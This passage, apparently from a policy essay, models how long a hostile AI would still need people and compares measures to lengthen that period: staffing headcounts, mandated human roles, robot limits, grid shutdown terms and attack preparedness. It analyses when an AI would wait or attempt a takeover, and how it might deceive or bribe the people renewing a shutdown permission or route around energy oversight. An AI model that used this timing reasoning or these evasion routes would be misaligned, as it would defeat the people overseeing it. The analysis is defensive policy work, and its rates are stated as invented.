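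Keeping that ability for longer would help much more. If the rate halved every two years instead of every year, the chance would be 51% after five years and eventually approach 58%. Doubling the starting rate to 60% a year would lead to the same eventual chance. The rate could also rise if researchers got better at detecting hostile AI faster than people came to rely on AI. If it grew by a fifth each year, the chance after five years would be 91%.

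The same numbers affect whether the AI should wait. Suppose that if it waited five years without being caught, it would then have a 90% chance of taking over. At the steady rate of discovery, waiting gives it a 20% chance overall, so it would do better to act immediately if its current chance were higher than that. At the falling rate, waiting gives it a 59% chance, and it would probably wait. Good oversight might therefore provoke an early attempt, while the AI still needs people and has fewer resources. Such an attempt is more likely to fail, but it could still do terrible damage.

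All the rates here are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The model also treats discovery and correction as one event, although people might discover a problem and then argue about it for years. It can't predict what will happen, but it helps compare policies. Some policies would lengthen the gap, while others would help people keep noticing and correcting problems during it.

### Measures that would lengthen or use the gap

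#### Counting the people AI needs

Governments could start on the headcount that Cotra wants by asking power companies, chip makers and data centres how few staff they could run with, how long it takes to train a replacement, and which jobs AI already directs.

A headcount alone would be falsely reassuring if millions of people still worked in the stack while AI made nearly all the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that might show whether people still had control, such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how much economic output comes from AI rather than from human labour or other capital.

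Companies would object that staffing figures reveal how their factories work, and that rivals abroad would not have to publish theirs. Confidential reports to a regulator would remove most of that disadvantage. A harder problem is that companies could keep a few unnecessary workers on the books if they expected a low number to bring new rules. Inspectors would have to check how the factories ran when those workers stayed at home.

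#### Keeping people in power and chip making

A government could require that people, not machines, do certain jobs in power stations, grid control rooms and chip factories. Paying 100,000 people $150,000 each would cost $15 billion a year, or about 0.05% of US output.

Speed is a bigger problem than wages. A human role protects people only if production stops without it, but a factory that has to wait for people can be outgrown by one elsewhere that doesn't. A law that required only a supervisor's signature would barely slow production, but it would also give people little protection. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that don't apply to AI, so current law encourages them to automate.

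Some roles could let people stop production without slowing it in normal operation. For example, a data centre might shut down unless a person physically renewed its permission to run each week. The renewal would take a few minutes, so companies would lose little by accepting it. The AI could still deceive or bribe that person, or arrange for someone to bypass the shutdown mechanism. Requiring several people with different employers to renew the permission would make this harder.

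Skills might disappear even if the jobs remained. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in training once they think AI will take over a job, even before it can. A country that wanted people who could run its chip factories would have to keep training them and let them practise on real machines without AI help. That would reduce output somewhat, and a company under pressure from competitors would be tempted to skip the training.

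#### Limiting robots

Limits on robots would lengthen the gap most directly. Governments could require licenses for humanoid robots, cap how many each company may own, or forbid factories where robots build robots without human staff.

Binder's objection to banning an industrial explosion applies here too, since any country that allowed the robots would outgrow the rest. Even if the United States and China reached an agreement, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology. If output doubled every year, a country two years ahead would produce four times as much as the others, and much of that could be weapons.

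A complete ban is unlikely to last because countries could grow faster by breaking it. They would gain less by breaking a narrower limit, such as a rule that each robot factory must keep a few hundred people in essential jobs, because it would slow growth less. Large factories are hard to hide, which would help inspectors, but it might be difficult to tell from outside whether the people inside were essential.

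In the toy model, limits on robots do little good by themselves if people are quickly losing the ability to act. People would still work in the mines while AI took over the planning departments. The limits would also deny people some of the benefits of robots, such as care for the elderly and fewer deaths in dangerous jobs. The case for limits is much stronger if governments use the extra years to improve detection and keep people in charge of other decisions.

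#### Overseeing the energy supply

Large data centres need land, power lines and permission to connect to the grid, so they are harder to hide or move than software. Before connecting one, a grid operator could require its owner to declare whether it would train or run advanced AI, who its main customers would be, and how to shut it down safely. Inspectors could check these claims.

Similar rules already exist for other purposes. The European Union requires data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy use each year. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has a separate rate for cryptocurrency miners that lets it order them to cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Under the same terms, a 500-megawatt AI data centre would have to drop to 25 megawatts. The 300 hours amount to only twelve and a half days, which might be long enough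 to investigate an emergency but not to keep a hostile AI switched off.

Companies could avoid energy rules by building in another country, generating their own power, or spreading their computers over many smaller sites. Governments that want investment would have a reason to make this easy. Rules for private generators and a register of where the most advanced chips are would close some of these loopholes, but not in countries that refused to take part. Energy oversight would therefore work best against large, expensive systems and do little against an AI that could run on a few ordinary computers.

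Regulators would also need to know what else a data centre was doing. If it handled hospital records and bank payments, cutting its power would hurt people immediately, while the danger from the AI might still look uncertain. Owners could identify in advance which work can stop at once, which would usually include training new models. Whoever orders the power cut would need a way to reach the power station that didn't pass through systems the AI controlled.

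#### Preparing for an attack

Vermeer opposes shutting AI down, because people care a great deal about its likely benefits and the risk of extinction is very uncertain. In Scientific American, he recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most dangerous greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance, and investing in AI safety research. The Existential Risk Observatory considers his approach irresponsible because it amounts to waiting to see what happens.

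His recommendations would make an attack during the gap less deadly, but they wouldn't make the gap longer or prevent an AI from taking control without violence. Competition is less of an obstacle to some of them than to limits on AI. For example, a country that detects pandemics sooner benefits even if its rivals do nothing. Nuclear reductions are an exception, because each country wants the others to disarm too.
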